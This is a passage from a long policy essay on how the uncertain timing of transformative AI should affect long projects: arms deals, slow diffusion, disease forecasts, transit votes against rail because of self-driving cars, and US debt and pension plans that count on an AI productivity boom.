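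She should also ask how long such a deal would last. Astral Codex Ten gives several reasons to expect decades at most. Arms-control agreements tend to collapse. The nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years, and New START, between the United States and Russia, expired in 2026. A government that hid 1.5% of its chips might reach a dangerous breakthrough after somewhat more than a decade. And as chips and algorithms improve, training a dangerous model will eventually take only a university's computers, which inspectors could not find. She therefore cannot count on any such deal to protect a thirty-year project for its full length.

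The AI Futures Project gives something like Plan A from *AI 2040* a 5–20% chance of happening. A reader commenting on the launch post thought the project had neglected the politics. He doubted that presidential candidates would connect AI safety with a deal with China, and thought the government might take over the AI companies instead. Nationalisation alone would not make AI late, since a government could race to build it as hard as a company could.

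### If capable AI spreads slowly

Transformative AI could also come late even if progress in the laboratories doesn't slow. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly and call the technology transformative. But they think the speed of society's transformation will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on AI's capabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor had already counted electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies in this sense in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. On the LEAP panel's scale, AI that changed the world only as much as electricity did would fall just short of transformative.

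In medicine, for example, some people expect superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases quickly. Others reply that AI may find drugs faster, but clinical trials will still take years because of regulation and safety. Kapoor and his co-authors accept this reply and ask what would make trials faster, such as more testing by computer simulation or different approval rules.

Suppose a new drug takes four years to discover and eight to test. AI that made discovery instant would cut the total from twelve years to eight. Halving the length of trials would save four years, which is a third of the wait without AI and half of the wait with it. With AI, there would also be more drugs waiting to go through trials. So reforming a slow institution can become more valuable as AI improves, even if the reform takes ten years.

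The main objection to the case for slow spread is that a sufficiently capable AI would find ways around slow institutions or replace them. Kapoor and colleagues call this view technological determinism and note that many heads of AI companies hold it. Some of the industry's harshest critics also hold it. Kapoor and colleagues answer in part that AI is improving much faster at tasks whose results are easy to check than at open-ended ones. When they first tested whether AI agents can do open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. This result is compatible with METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has doubled, because that estimate concerns well-defined tasks. But the rejected papers are evidence about current agents, and the disagreement is about much more capable ones. The case for slow spread is stronger where a human body or a legal process sets the pace,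 as in a clinical trial that has to follow patients for five years.

In this world, wealth would grow unevenly, with large gains in sectors where firms can adopt AI freely and small gains where licences, liability or habit slow adoption. Politicians would argue about which of those barriers protect the public rather than the people already in the trade. A project's prospects would depend on its sector. For example, training translators is risky even if transformative AI is decades away, while training nurses could remain useful for a long time.

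### Disease and poverty in a slow world

In the tenth wave of the LEAP survey, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in June and July 2026, experts forecast how many people tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria would kill in 2050. Together, these diseases killed about 2.5 million people in 2023. The median expert expects them to kill 1.65 million in 2050 if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and 500,000 if it progresses rapidly.

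The gap grows gradually, to more than a million lives a year by 2050. If deaths fell in a straight line from the 2023 figure, the three diseases would kill about 22 million people from 2027 to 2036 under slow progress and 19 million under rapid progress. From 2027 to 2050, the totals would be about 48 million and 32 million, respectively. If the good a health programme does is proportional to the number of deaths still occurring, rapid AI would remove about a sixth of its value over the first ten years, a third over the whole period, and 70% in 2050 itself. Rapid AI would therefore only slightly reduce the value of a programme that distributes bed nets next year. It would reduce the value of a vaccine that reaches patients in the late 2040s much more, though the vaccine would still be worth something.

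Many forecasters doubted that drugs discovered by AI would do much to reduce these deaths in the near term, because the main causes are poverty and inadequate health systems. Several thought AI could help by reducing poverty. But the median expert expects emerging and developing economies to grow by only about 6% in 2050 even if AI progresses rapidly, compared with 4.4% in 2025. Some panellists feared that AI and robots would bring manufacturing back to rich countries and close off the usual route out of poverty. Funding for clinics, health workers and reliable supplies of medicine would therefore be useful whether AI progress is fast or slow, and would be needed for longer if it is slow.

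*Introducing LEAP* describes the slow scenario as one in which AI is a useful assistant but falls short of transformative impact. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) argues that the scenario's details for 2030 already amount to AGI or something close to it. The scenario also stops at 2030, so it does not imply late arrival. The forecast of 1.65 million therefore includes futures in which transformative AI arrives in the 2030s or 2040s and saves many lives. If it had still not arrived by 2050, deaths would probably be higher, and higher still if governments and donors had cut health programmes in the meantime because they expected AI to make them unnecessary.

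## Self-driving cars and the votes on public transit

Opponents of public transit have already asked American voters to reject long projects, arguing that a form of AI would soon make them useless. Voters in Pinellas County, Florida, in 2014, the Seattle region in 2016 and Nashville in 2018 considered plans to raise taxes to improve buses and build light rail. The rail lines would take roughly fifteen to twenty-five years to build, and opponents said that self-driving cars would do the job better by then.

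The voters faced much the same choice as the foundation did with its schools, although self-driving cars are not transformative AI. They had to decide how much to spend on a slow project when a new technology might achieve the same goal first.

### Three ballot measures

The Florida plan, Greenlight Pinellas, would have raised the county's sales tax from 7% to 8%. According to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Voters Reject Three Rail Transit Boondoggles*, it would have cost $2.2 billion, including $1.6 billion for a 24-mile line between St. Petersburg and Clearwater. It would also have expanded bus service by 65%. Jeff Brandes, a Republican state senator who opposed the plan, liked to say of it, "It's like they're designing the pony express in the world of the telegraph." Morris reported in *Are Trains and Self-Driving Cars Headed for a (Political) Collision?* that Brandes expected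 technology to transform mass transit within fifteen or twenty years. That would be between 2029 and 2034, just as the trains started running. He preferred rapid buses, which need less construction. Voters rejected the plan by 62% to 38%.

Voters approved Sound Transit 3 (ST3), a $54 billion plan to extend light rail and other transit around Seattle over twenty-five years, despite opposition from Bryan Mistele, the chief executive of the traffic-data company Inrix. In the *Seattle Times*, he called it a project "that largely will be obsolete before it is complete", implying that it would be obsolete by about 2040 (quoted in Seattle Weekly's *Assphalt*). He also complained that ST3 would add only 1% of daily trips to transit by then (extract in Kirkland Views, 2016).

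Nashville's plan included 26 miles of light rail, a 1.8-mile tunnel under downtown and four rapid-bus routes. *Derailed* (Accuardi, 2019) puts the cost at $5.4 billion for construction in 2017 dollars, or $8.9 billion with operations, maintenance and debt payments through 2032. The main opposition group, NoTax4Tracks, claimed that new technology, above all self-driving cars, would make the system obsolete within fifteen to twenty years, Apolitical reported. That meant between 2033 and 2038. Robert Swope, a member of the city's council, told voters that self-driving buses could be ready in "12 months, not 12 years", according to WPLN's *Nashville Councilman Wants Self-Driving Buses And Stacked Interstates*. On May 1, 2018, voters rejected the plan by 64% to 36%.

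### How the forecasts turned out

The opponents predicted that driverless cars would arrive and that people would then stop needing trains and buses. They were right that the cars would arrive, and some of their critics were badly wrong about it. In 2018 the advocacy group TransitCenter was still asking, in *Robot Cars vs. Transit*, whether the technology would ever get past testing. Autonomous cars had reached greater Phoenix by early 2020, and Planning Magazine counts more than 700 fully driverless ones there today, over about 315 square miles.

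The forecasts with near dates did worse. Swope's twelve months ended in April 2019. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, opened its Nashville service to everyone only in June 2026, with cars instead of buses. Byrom (2026), in *Waymo Cars Back On The Road And Accepting Passengers*, gives the service area as 60 square miles, about a ninth of the county. In 2014 Sven Beiker, who ran Stanford's automotive research centre, told Morris that networks of small driverless pods would be running in dense city centres by the end of the decade. He thought highways would take more than fifteen years, but Waymo was carrying passengers on freeways within twelve.

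On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a construction zone on a California freeway, and the next day another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California barred the company from its freeways on November 11. Waymo then paused freeway rides everywhere it offered them (Kelety 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*), which was in five of its thirteen operating areas (Aguilar Prieto 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Freeway trips would compete more directly than other trips with a long rail line like Seattle's, and commuters who relied on them lost them overnight.

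Waymo's robotaxi service is still running on city streets and is large by the standards of a few years ago. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the company gives more than half a million rides a week and that its own analysis finds far fewer injury crashes than among human drivers. American light rail alone carried 498 million passengers a year, or about 9.6 million a week, according to federal figures that Nashville's transit campaign cited in 2017. Waymo's rides come to roughly a twentieth of that, nearly seven years after autonomous cars appeared in Phoenix.

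If Waymo's rides doubled every year, they would pass the old light rail figure in early 2031, within the period Brandes named, so it is too early to say that Brandes, Mistele or NoTax4Tracks got the date wrong. But their case depended on the cars being cheap as well as common. Jarrett Walker, a transit consultant in Portland, wrote in 2025 that Waymo's fares were close to those of Uber and Lyft and far above a bus fare. Readers quote the passage under Human Transit's *Should We Let Public Transit Die?* (2025).

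A city that uses a survival probability S(T) to judge a rail line should therefore use the chance that driverless cars have not taken the line's passengers by year T. This is higher than the chance that driverless cars do not exist by then, and the gap between their arrival and their taking the line's passengers is already more than six years. Similarly, a forecast of when AI will outperform human researchers is not a forecast of when schooling will lose its value in the economy.

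The gap might be much shorter for transformative AI. Waymo has to buy cars, map streets and satisfy regulators one region at a time. AI that does office work can reach millions of customers through computers they already own, and AI that doubles the rate of technological progress would also speed up building the machines it needs. Robotaxis' record is better evidence about regulated AI that has to act in the physical world than about AI in general.

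### How many people fit in a lane

In *no, autonomous cars will not "abolish transit" in dense cities*, published on Human Transit, Walker replied to Brandes that better technology cannot give a city more space. He argued that dense cities have little space per person, and that cars take up too much of it because they put walls around every one or two travellers. Even if software lets cars drive closer together, a trainload of people in cars will not fit into the same street.

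Most of the figures below come from *Pave Over the Subway?* (Badger, 2018) and TransitCenter. The rows for cars on highways assume 1.5 people per occupied car, as Brent White of Seattle Transit Blog did in 2016. The third row also assumes that driverless cars would run empty 40% of the time, as TransitCenter found that for-hire cars did in Manhattan.

| Lane or track | Vehicles per hour | People per hour |
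|---|---|---|
| Highway lane, ordinary cars | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Highway lane, self-driving cars at four times the flow | 8,000 | 12,000 |
| The same, with cars empty 40% of the time | 8,000 | 7,200 |
| Private vehicles, TransitCenter's range | – | 600–1,600 |
| Dedicated lane or track for buses or trains | – | 10,000–25,000 |
| Best rail systems | – | More than 50,000 |

Fourfold flow is an optimistic guess for self-driving cars, and even then each car would need to carry more than six people to match the best rail systems. The comparison is closer for light rail, the kind of line Nashville wanted. The Eno Center for Transportation (2018) points out that "light" refers to capacity, and a highway lane full of self-driving cars would come within TransitCenter's range for dedicated transit if the cars were never empty. But quadrupling the top of TransitCenter's own range for private vehicles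 would give only 6,400 people an hour.

White's figures for central Seattle give a similar result. He wrote that 35% of people there took transit, which used 10% of the space. If everyone else used the remaining 90%, transit moved almost five times as many people through the same amount of space. Self-driving cars that doubled the flow of traffic would close less than half of that gap. Cheap driverless travel would also tempt people to make more trips, which could fill the roads again.

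But capacity matters only where enough people want to travel the same way at the same time, since an empty train saves no space. Nashville's transit service area has about 1,300 residents per square mile, and 2.2% of its commuters use transit. Walker conceded from the start that driverless taxis would probably beat transit in low-density places that are not getting denser. A reader replying to Human Transit's *Should Transit Agencies Panic?* (2018) thought this conceded most of the argument, because the point about space applies only to dense cities, which most transit agencies do not serve. On this reasoning, Mistele picked the worst of the three places to make his case.

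The best reply to Walker came from Onux, a commenter on his 2025 post, who proposed that transit agencies, rather than private owners, buy driverless vehicles. Onux estimated that seven or eight people splitting the cost of a Waymo ride would each pay less than a bus fare, and said small vehicles could come every few minutes to suburbs that now get a bus every half hour. Onux also argued that a fixed route is easier for software than a taxi trip to any address. Other readers objected that bus drivers also help passengers in wheelchairs and keep order, and that driverless buses are still unproven in snow. In 2014, a traffic engineer had argued that driverless vehicles could carry as many people through a busy London junction as buses do, provided they were the size of buses and behaved like them.

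Onux's proposal is a good argument against laying expensive tracks in a spread-out county but a poor one against spending on transit, because shared driverless vehicles would still need stops, lanes and a public agency to run them. The same software could also help trains. In 2026 The Urbanist published a proposal to rescue ST3 with shorter, more frequent automated trains like Copenhagen's. In the earlier formula, a rail line's factor n could rise if robotaxis brought passengers to its stations, or fall towards zero if they carried those passengers for the whole trip.

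Transit agencies have problems unrelated to self-driving cars. By 2018, ridership was falling in 31 of the 35 largest American metropolitan areas, according to Apolitical. Seattle's was growing, but its trouble has been money. Teresa Mosqueda, a member of Sound Transit's board, described "rapidly escalating costs" in March 2026 (Mosqueda (2026), in *Mosqueda issues statement on cost-saving options for ST3*), and the board has been looking for ways to make the plan affordable. The mayor of Issaquah, a suburb waiting for its line, thinks the remaining projects could be finished five to ten years sooner, without higher taxes, if the financing were changed (Mullet (2026)).

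These delays make Mistele's prediction more likely to be right. Every extra year of construction delays the project's benefits and gives driverless cars another year to attract its passengers. A funder of any slow project should expect a similar effect and should use the project's probable completion date instead of the advertised one.

### What moved the voters

The Nashville and Pinellas plans would be examples of a public bet on early AI if the self-driving argument defeated them, but there is little evidence that it did. By the Eno Center's count, 79,327 people voted against the Nashville plan and 44,636 voted for it. About 17,300 opponents, or 22%, would have had to switch sides to reverse the result. In Pinellas the share was 19%. Self-driving cars would therefore have had to be the deciding reason for about one opponent in five. None of the published accounts of polling in either place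 reports how many voters gave that reason, and what they do report suggests other reasons for the defeats.

In Pinellas, the sales tax was by far the most common reason for voting no, according to a poll of 400 voters taken within two days of the election (SaintPetersBlog's *Epilogue*). Of those who voted no, 38% said they would still have done so if the plan had dropped the trains and halved the tax increase. Before the vote, Morris wrote that driverless cars played a far smaller part in the debate than the tax did.

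Other Florida counties offer a rough comparison. On the same day, Polk County voted on a one-cent sales tax for buses and roads, and Alachua County voted on one for roads, buses, cycling and walking. According to Plan Hillsborough, Polk's measure lost by 72% to 28% and Alachua's by 60% to 40%. Neither measure, as described there, included the light rail that Brandes had compared to the pony express. Expecting better cars is an unlikely reason for voters to reject a tax for roads.

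The reasons for the defeat in Nashville are less clear. More than half of voters still supported the plan in January 2018. At the end of that month, Megan Barry, the popular mayor who had led the campaign, admitted to an affair with her former bodyguard, and in March she resigned and pleaded guilty to theft. Accuardi, who drew on more than forty interviews, reports that support fell most after her resignation. He also blames a rushed and secretive planning process and a campaign that neglected African American voters. The Eno Center doubts that the scandal decided such a lopsided vote and puts more weight on the sales tax, which would have risen to 10.25%, tied for the highest in the country.

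The plan's opponents campaigned mainly on its cost. NoTax4Tracks first advertised against the tax, then claimed that the plan would cost each household $43,000. Its spokesman told African American audiences, "They get the light rail, we get the bus and the bill." Americans for Prosperity, a group funded by the Koch brothers, made almost 42,000 phone calls and knocked on more than 6,000 doors. Portside's *Koch Brothers Are Killing Public Transit Projects*, a reprint of a *New York Times* investigation, includes the doorstep script, in which canvassers asked about the sales tax. The group said elsewhere that driverless vehicles would replace trains, but its canvassers evidently expected arguing against the tax to win more votes.

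TransitCenter claimed soon after the vote that propaganda about autonomous vehicles had helped to defeat the plan. Accuardi's much more detailed study, which TransitCenter published the following year, mentions a perception that light rail was "outdated" only as one item in a list of further criticisms. TransitCenter favours transit and had advised Barry's office, so it had some reason to blame outsiders. That makes the later study's emphasis on the campaign's own mistakes more believable. The Eno Center's account of the defeat does not mention self-driving cars.

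The argument may still have helped indirectly. Randal O'Toole of the libertarian Cato Institute, who campaigned against rail in Nashville, acknowledged to Badger that he had considered transit a waste of money long before driverless cars came along. The cars gave him a hopeful alternative to offer. Voters who disliked the tax could tell themselves they were waiting for something better, and no poll would show that.

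Anyone who consistently believed the forecast would also have opposed other spending. Shane Phillips, a blogger quoted in Streetsblog's *Florida Republican*, suggested that if self-driving cars were about to significantly increase road capacity and end the need for parking, Pinellas should stop building roads and parking. Americans for Prosperity, however, continued to support spending on highways. The same test is useful outside transport: when someone says that AI makes a project pointless, we can ask which of their own favourite projects they have dropped for that reason.

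### What the delay cost Nashville

Nashville voted again in November 2024, six and a half years after the defeat, and approved a new plan with about 66% of the vote, according to a reader of Human Transit's *Nashville* (2024). Campaigners in 2018 had warned that a second attempt would take five to ten years. The new plan relied on buses, sidewalks and traffic signals and left out light rail, so it was not simply the 2018 plan approved late.

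Bus passengers have the clearest case that they lost out. The 2018 plan called for a bus at least every fifteen minutes at peak times on the ten busiest routes by 2019, and service for twenty hours a day except on Sundays (Streetsblog, *Is Nashville Finally Ready to Invest in Transit?*, 2017). Passengers went without those improvements for about six years, although the pandemic would have emptied many of the buses for part of that time. Residents did keep the money they would have paid in higher taxes.

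For the rail lines, only a hypothetical estimate is possible. Suppose the $5.4 billion system would have brought benefits worth $8.1 billion, a net gain of $2.7 billion. Suppose also that construction prices rise two percentage points a year faster than other prices, and that the city discounts the future at 4% a year. Building the system six and a half years later would cost $6.1 billion in 2017 dollars. The net gain would shrink to $2.0 billion, or $1.5 billion after discounting for the delay. Waiting would therefore have cost the city $1.2 billion, or 44% of the original net gain.

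Suppose that self-driving cars cut the benefits to $2.7 billion. The city would then lose $2.7 billion by building at once and nothing by waiting and cancelling. If we compare these two regrets, waiting is better when the chance of the bad outcome is above about 30%. A cautious city could reasonably have put the chance that high for a low-density county, and lower for Seattle.

But that calculation assumes that the city will know which outcome it faces by the end of the wait. Nashville did not know, because Waymo opened to the public there nineteen months after the second vote, and nobody can yet say how many bus or train passengers it will take. The city learned very little during the delay about the effects it was supposedly waiting to see. People who postpone a school or a clinic until the effects of AI are clear run the same risk, since they may become clear only after transformative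 AI has arrived.

The forecast's share of the blame for Nashville's loss depends on how many votes the forecast changed. If it changed fewer than 17,300, the plan would have failed without it, and the tax, the scandal and the campaign are to blame.

Voters could only accept or reject one plan, but the planners had considered others. Their 2016 study included a version with six bus rapid transit lines and no light rail, for $2.4 billion instead of $5.4 billion. Starting with buses would have left the city free to add trains later, once it knew more about self-driving cars. A week after the defeat, the Eno Center thought voters might accept a cheaper plan without light rail within a year or two.

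## Pensions, public debt and population policy built on an AI productivity boom

A national government can bet far more on early AI than a city can by turning down a rail line, because it borrows against income the country will earn decades from now and promises pensions to people still at school. If AI soon makes the economy grow much faster, debts and pensions that look unaffordable today could become easy to pay.

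The clearest example is the United States. The Congressional Budget Office's *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (Swagel, 2026) projects that federal debt held by the public will rise from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 120% in 2036 and 175% in 2056 if laws stay the same. Social Security, the public pension system, will use up the reserves in its retirement fund in 2032. After that, it will be able to pay only 78% of promised retirement benefits, according to the Center for Retirement Research at Boston College (2026).

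### What official forecasters assume about AI

In February 2026, the Congressional Budget Office's forecast included a separate, small allowance for AI for the first time. The American Enterprise Institute puts it at 0.1 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year through 2036, which would make the economy 1% larger by then, according to Fortune (2026). The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, estimated in September 2025 that AI's contribution would peak at 0.2 points in 2032 and then fall below 0.04.

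The trustees of Social Security do not raise their productivity growth forecast to account for AI. Their actuaries explain in the Social Security Administration's *The Long-Range Economic Assumptions for the 2026 Trustees Report* (2026) that a temporary boost from AI would help lift growth from its slow recent pace to the long-run average they already assume. Output per hour grew by only 1.2% a year from 2007 to 2019, compared with 1.63% in their main forecast, so the trustees may already be relying on a modest AI boom. Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility, by contrast, cut its medium-term productivity growth forecast from 1.3% to 1.0% in November 2025.

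| Forecaster | Measure | Period | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBO | Output per worker | 2026–2030 | 1.6% |
| CBO | Output per worker | 2031–2036 | 1.4% |
| Social Security trustees | Output per hour | Long run | 1.63% (range 1.33–1.93%) |
| White House budget office | Output per hour | 2035 | 2.41% |
| S&P Global | Output per hour, businesses outside farming | 2035–2055 | 2.04% |
| Moody's Analytics | Output per hour, businesses outside farming | 2036–2056 | 2.13% |
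| UK Office for Budget Responsibility | Output per hour | Medium term | 1.0% |

The two private forecasts are less optimistic than they look, because the trustees' figure for businesses outside farming is 2.00%. The White House is the outlier, expecting the whole economy to grow by 3.0% a year, against CBO's 1.8%. Over ten years, that difference would make the economy about 12% larger.

Americans also disagree about whether the boom has already begun. Labour productivity has grown by 2.4% a year since 2022, up from 1.3% between 2013 and 2019. Philip Luck of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, attributes the increase to firms that kept more workers than they needed during the pandemic and later worked off the surplus. Huxiu's *美国生产率增长非AI驱动，财政决策或存万亿级债务风险* (2026) summarises his evidence. Adjusted for how hard firms were using their workers and equipment,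 productivity rose by 0.07% in the year to March 2026, and none of six measures of AI use explained which industries sped up.

Luck warns that the government could borrow $2.2 trillion more over ten years if the recent gains fade. He estimates that each 0.1 points of productivity growth is worth about $300 billion, so that much extra borrowing implies growth about 0.7 points below forecast. AI accounts for only 0.1 of those 0.7 points in CBO's forecast. The next forecast, due in early 2027, will probably rely on AI more. Swagel has said that it will include the agency's views on AI and that future growth will be stronger (Ma 2026, *CBO chief warns it's 'probably not plausible' that a strong economy alone*).

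### How growth changes the debt

Economists usually measure public debt against GDP, since a richer country can carry more of it. Next year's debt ratio is

this year's ratio × (1 + r) / (1 + g) + primary deficit,

where r is the average interest rate on the debt, g is the growth of GDP before adjusting for inflation, and the primary deficit is the gap between spending other than interest and revenue, as a share of GDP. When r equals g, growth cancels out interest and the ratio rises each year by exactly the primary deficit.

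The United States is close to this situation. CBO's projections imply growth of about 3.9% a year over the next decade, an average interest rate that rises from 3.4% to 4.0%, and a primary deficit of 2.1% of GDP at the decade's end. If interest and growth rates both stay at 3.9% and the primary deficit stays at 2.1% of GDP, debt rises from 101% of GDP to 143% in twenty years.

Now suppose AI adds half a point a year to growth. The result depends on what happens to interest rates and the primary deficit.

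| Growth | Interest rate | Primary deficit | Debt after twenty years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.9% | 3.9% | 2.1% of GDP | 143% of GDP |
| 4.4% | 3.9% | 2.1% of GDP | 132% |
| 4.4% | 3.9% | Shrinks as the economy grows | 122% |
| 4.4% | 4.4% | Shrinks as the economy grows | 133% |
| 4.4% | 4.4% | 2.1% of GDP | 143% |

Where the primary deficit shrinks, the rule used here is that tax revenue and half of non-interest spending keep pace with the larger economy, while the other half of that spending stays at the dollar amounts already planned. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *Don't Count on Growth to Fix the Debt* (2026) calculates that a tenth of a point of extra growth would cut the debt by 1.6% of GDP by 2036, or about 8% for half a point, which is close to the 7.7% this rule gives.

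Even in the best of these cases, the debt ratio is higher in twenty years than today. In the worst, the boom makes no difference to the ratio, although the country is 10% richer.

The same formula helps explain why experts disagree widely about how much growth would hold the debt steady. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026, "With 3% growth, we grow our way out of this." The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget puts the figure at 3.3% a year after inflation, Penn Wharton at 3.5–4%, and Swagel at 5–6%. The Committee's 3.3% is CBO's forecast plus 1.5 points, which is enough if extra growth shrinks the primary deficit and does not change interest rates. If interest is 4.5% and the primary deficit stays at its current 2.6% of GDP, growth has to reach 7.3% before adjusting for inflation, within Swagel's rough estimate of 7–8%.

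So Bessent is closer to the outside estimates than you would think from Swagel's number, but he needs everything else to go well. The American economy has grown by 3% or more in only four of the last twenty years, and never two years in a row.

### Why a modest boom pays less than it seems

Interest rates tend to rise with growth, because firms borrow to invest in new technology and people who expect to be richer save less. CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) cites faster productivity growth as one reason rates will stay above their average of the past decade. The government's interest costs respond gradually, because existing bonds keep their rates until they mature. According to Bove (2026), in *AI’s $2.2 trillion deficit fix is already half fake, economists say*, a working paper by economists at Brookings and the Federal Reserve estimates that AI would add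 about $60 billion to interest costs in 2036. That is about a tenth of a percentage point on the $56 trillion of debt that CBO projects for that year. The rows in the table where interest rates rise by as much as growth are therefore pessimistic, at least for the first ten years.

Pensions also grow with the economy. In the United States, a new retiree's benefit is tied to average wages, so when AI raises pay, it raises future pensions too. Once set, the benefit rises only with prices, so a wage boom helps the system by making older pensions smaller relative to current wages.

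As a rough calculation, suppose people draw pensions for twenty years, so the typical retiree stopped work ten years ago. The Social Security trustees expect wages to grow by 1.14% a year after inflation. If wages grew by 1.64% instead, the typical pension would be about 5% smaller relative to current wages. The trustees' *2026 OASDI Trustees Report* (2026) projects that the system will cost about 20% of taxable pay by the 2080s, so pensions 5% smaller would save about one percentage point of taxable pay. The gap between what the system collects and what it owes over the next 75 years averages 4.42% of taxable pay. Half a point of extra growth would close less than a quarter of that gap, and only after many years.

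The remaining problem is that tax revenue depends on who earns the extra income. American governments tax wages more heavily than profits or capital gains, so revenue grows more slowly if AI mainly enriches the owners of companies. Iselin and Nunn (2026), in *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System*, project that rapid AI growth would bring in up to $216 billion of extra federal revenue by 2030, but warn that a shift from labour to capital could reduce the gains.

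ITIF's *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* (2026) argues that this fear is overstated. ITIF thinks the tax base would erode only if labour's share fell far and stayed low, and it expects most displaced workers to find other jobs. Social Security's trustees are more optimistic still, assuming that workers' share of GDP will rise from 58.0% in 2025 to 61.2% in 2035, and to 60.5% even in their most pessimistic scenario. Even if ITIF is right and the share stays at 58.0%, total pay would be about 5% lower than in the trustees' main forecast, and payroll tax revenue would fall short by a similar proportion.

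In the Brookings and Federal Reserve economists' most favourable case, AI cuts the annual federal deficit from about 6% of GDP to 2%, a saving of $2.2 trillion by 2036. But AI medicine could add 3 million people of retirement age by then, disruption could push 6 million people out of the workforce, and an AI arms race could add $350 billion to defence spending over the decade. Together with higher interest costs and a weaker tax base, these effects could offset more than half of the saving.

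Aid for displaced workers is the main uncertainty in the Yale Budget Lab's modelling. If productivity grew strongly without mass unemployment, the debt ratio would level off, according to Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026). If many people lost their jobs and the government supported them, AI would still improve the budget, but by less.

### What a much larger boom would do

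All of these estimates concern AI that adds perhaps a percentage point or two to annual growth. People who expect transformative AI expect much faster growth, and in that case the offsets matter less. If AI adds five points a year instead of half a point, and interest rates also rise by five points, debt under the same spending rule falls from 101% of GDP to about 70% in twenty years. By then the economy is more than two and a half times as large as it would otherwise have been, and the half of spending that stayed at its planned level is a small share of it.

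A shift of income to capital could still undo this result. If annual revenue were lower than in that calculation by 1.6% of GDP, which is a little over a quarter of what payroll taxes now raise, debt would end up back at 101%. Brookings describes an extreme possibility in which AI systems run companies by themselves and reinvest most of the surplus, leaving little profit to tax under current law. But a country that rich could pass new taxes, so the obstacle would be political rather than economic.

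Social Security has a similar threshold. By the rough method above, wages would have to grow by about 5.5% a year after inflation, permanently, to cover all its long-run costs without reform. GDP growth at that rate would not be enough if wages stood still.

Congress might also spend an AI windfall instead of saving it. According to Bove, the internet boom helped cut the deficit by about 60% between 1992 and 2002, but the gains were gone within a decade. The Daily Economy's *AI Won’t Fix America’s Looming Debt Crisis* calls it naive to assume that lawmakers would use a windfall from AI to pay down the debt.

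The opposing case is therefore sound if the boom adds several percentage points a year and governments manage to tax it, but it doesn't justify relying on a boom of half a point, which most budget forecasters would consider generous.

### Public figures who expect AI to pay

Elon Musk said on a podcast in 2025 that large-scale AI and robotics are "pretty much the only thing that's going to solve the U.S. debt crisis" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). The investment firm Apollo published a chart titled *AI could solve the US fiscal problem* (2025). By August 2025, President Trump's economic team believed that deregulation and AI would bring lower inflation, faster growth and falling debt, according to The Irish Times' *Could AI help America out of its debt hole?* (2025). Bessent's remark about 3% growth is a weaker example because, in the words Ma quotes, he credited a strong underlying economy and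 the coming end of the conflict with Iran, and did not mention AI.

Officials have also used AI to argue for lower interest rates. Kitco's *US budget deficit to grow to $1.853 trillion in FY2026, CBO says* (2026) calls the expected productivity boost a "linchpin" of the administration's demands, and says that Kevin Warsh, then the nominee to chair the Federal Reserve, had adopted the argument too. They argue that AI will cut costs and hold down inflation, which would let the central bank lower rates. They may eventually be right, but companies have to build the data centres first, which raises demand for money, workers and equipment. In October 2026, long-term rates were at their highest in 24 years. Ma lists borrowing by AI companies among the causes, along with expensive oil, a strong economy and the size of the federal debt.

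Others have applied the same reasoning to population. At Davos in January 2026, Alex Karp, chief executive of the software company Palantir, said that AI made it hard to see why countries would need large-scale immigration, except of people with very specialised skills. Larry Fink, who runs the investment firm BlackRock, argued in 2024 that rich countries with shrinking populations could have an advantage, because they would adopt robots and AI faster and have fewer displaced workers to look after. Musk extended the reasoning to personal savings in January 2026, when he advised people not to worry about saving for a retirement ten or twenty years away, because the savings would not matter.

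It is harder to show that these remarks have changed any law. CBO estimates that the tax and spending act of 2025 will add $4.7 trillion to deficits over ten years and that tighter immigration enforcement will add $0.5 trillion, while higher tariffs will reduce them by $3 trillion. Congress had ordinary political reasons to cut taxes, and the administration had campaigned on immigration. Fortune reports that officials hope AI will soften the effects of a smaller workforce, but that is a reason to worry less about the policy rather than the reason for adopting it. The official forecast of 3% growth has a more direct effect, because it makes every tax cut look more affordable than it does under CBO's forecast.

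Jessica Riedl, a budget analyst, draws the opposite conclusion about policy in *Even an AI-sparked economic miracle will not save the federal budget* (2026). Riedl argues that AI is unlikely to produce the trillions of dollars in annual savings that would spare Congress hard decisions.

### Which delays can be made up later

If a government waits for an AI productivity boom that doesn't come, the harm depends on how quickly it can change course. It can raise taxes within a year, but a policy that raises the birth rate won't add 25-year-old workers for at least 25 years.

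Governments raise pension ages slowly because people need time to plan. In 1983 Congress voted to raise the age for a full pension from 65 to 67, and the first people who have to wait until 67 will turn 67 in 2027. A similar reform passed in 2027 would take full effect around 2070. One passed in 2037, after a decade of waiting for an AI productivity boom, would come too late to apply to many of the people now in their forties and fifties.

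Changes in birth rates take almost as long to affect pension finances. In 2026 the Social Security trustees lowered their long-run assumption from 1.90 children per woman to 1.75. The Social Security Administration (2026) found that this had very little effect on the date when the reserves run out, but the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *Analysis of the 2026 Social Security Trustees' Report* attributes a loss of 0.35% of taxable pay over 75 years to lower birth rates. If a family policy raised births in 2028, the extra children would start paying payroll taxes in the late 2040s, and until then they would need schools and childcare. A government that delayed such a policy by ten years could not later make up for the workers it missed.

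Immigration is the fastest of these, because an adult can start work soon after arriving, but one year's arrivals are few compared with a workforce built up over decades. The trustees also lowered their assumption about temporary and unauthorised arrivals by 150,000 a year. Over twenty years that is 3 million people, or 1.6% of the 185 million who now pay into Social Security. A government could make up for lost years by admitting more people later, but voters might reject the pace required.

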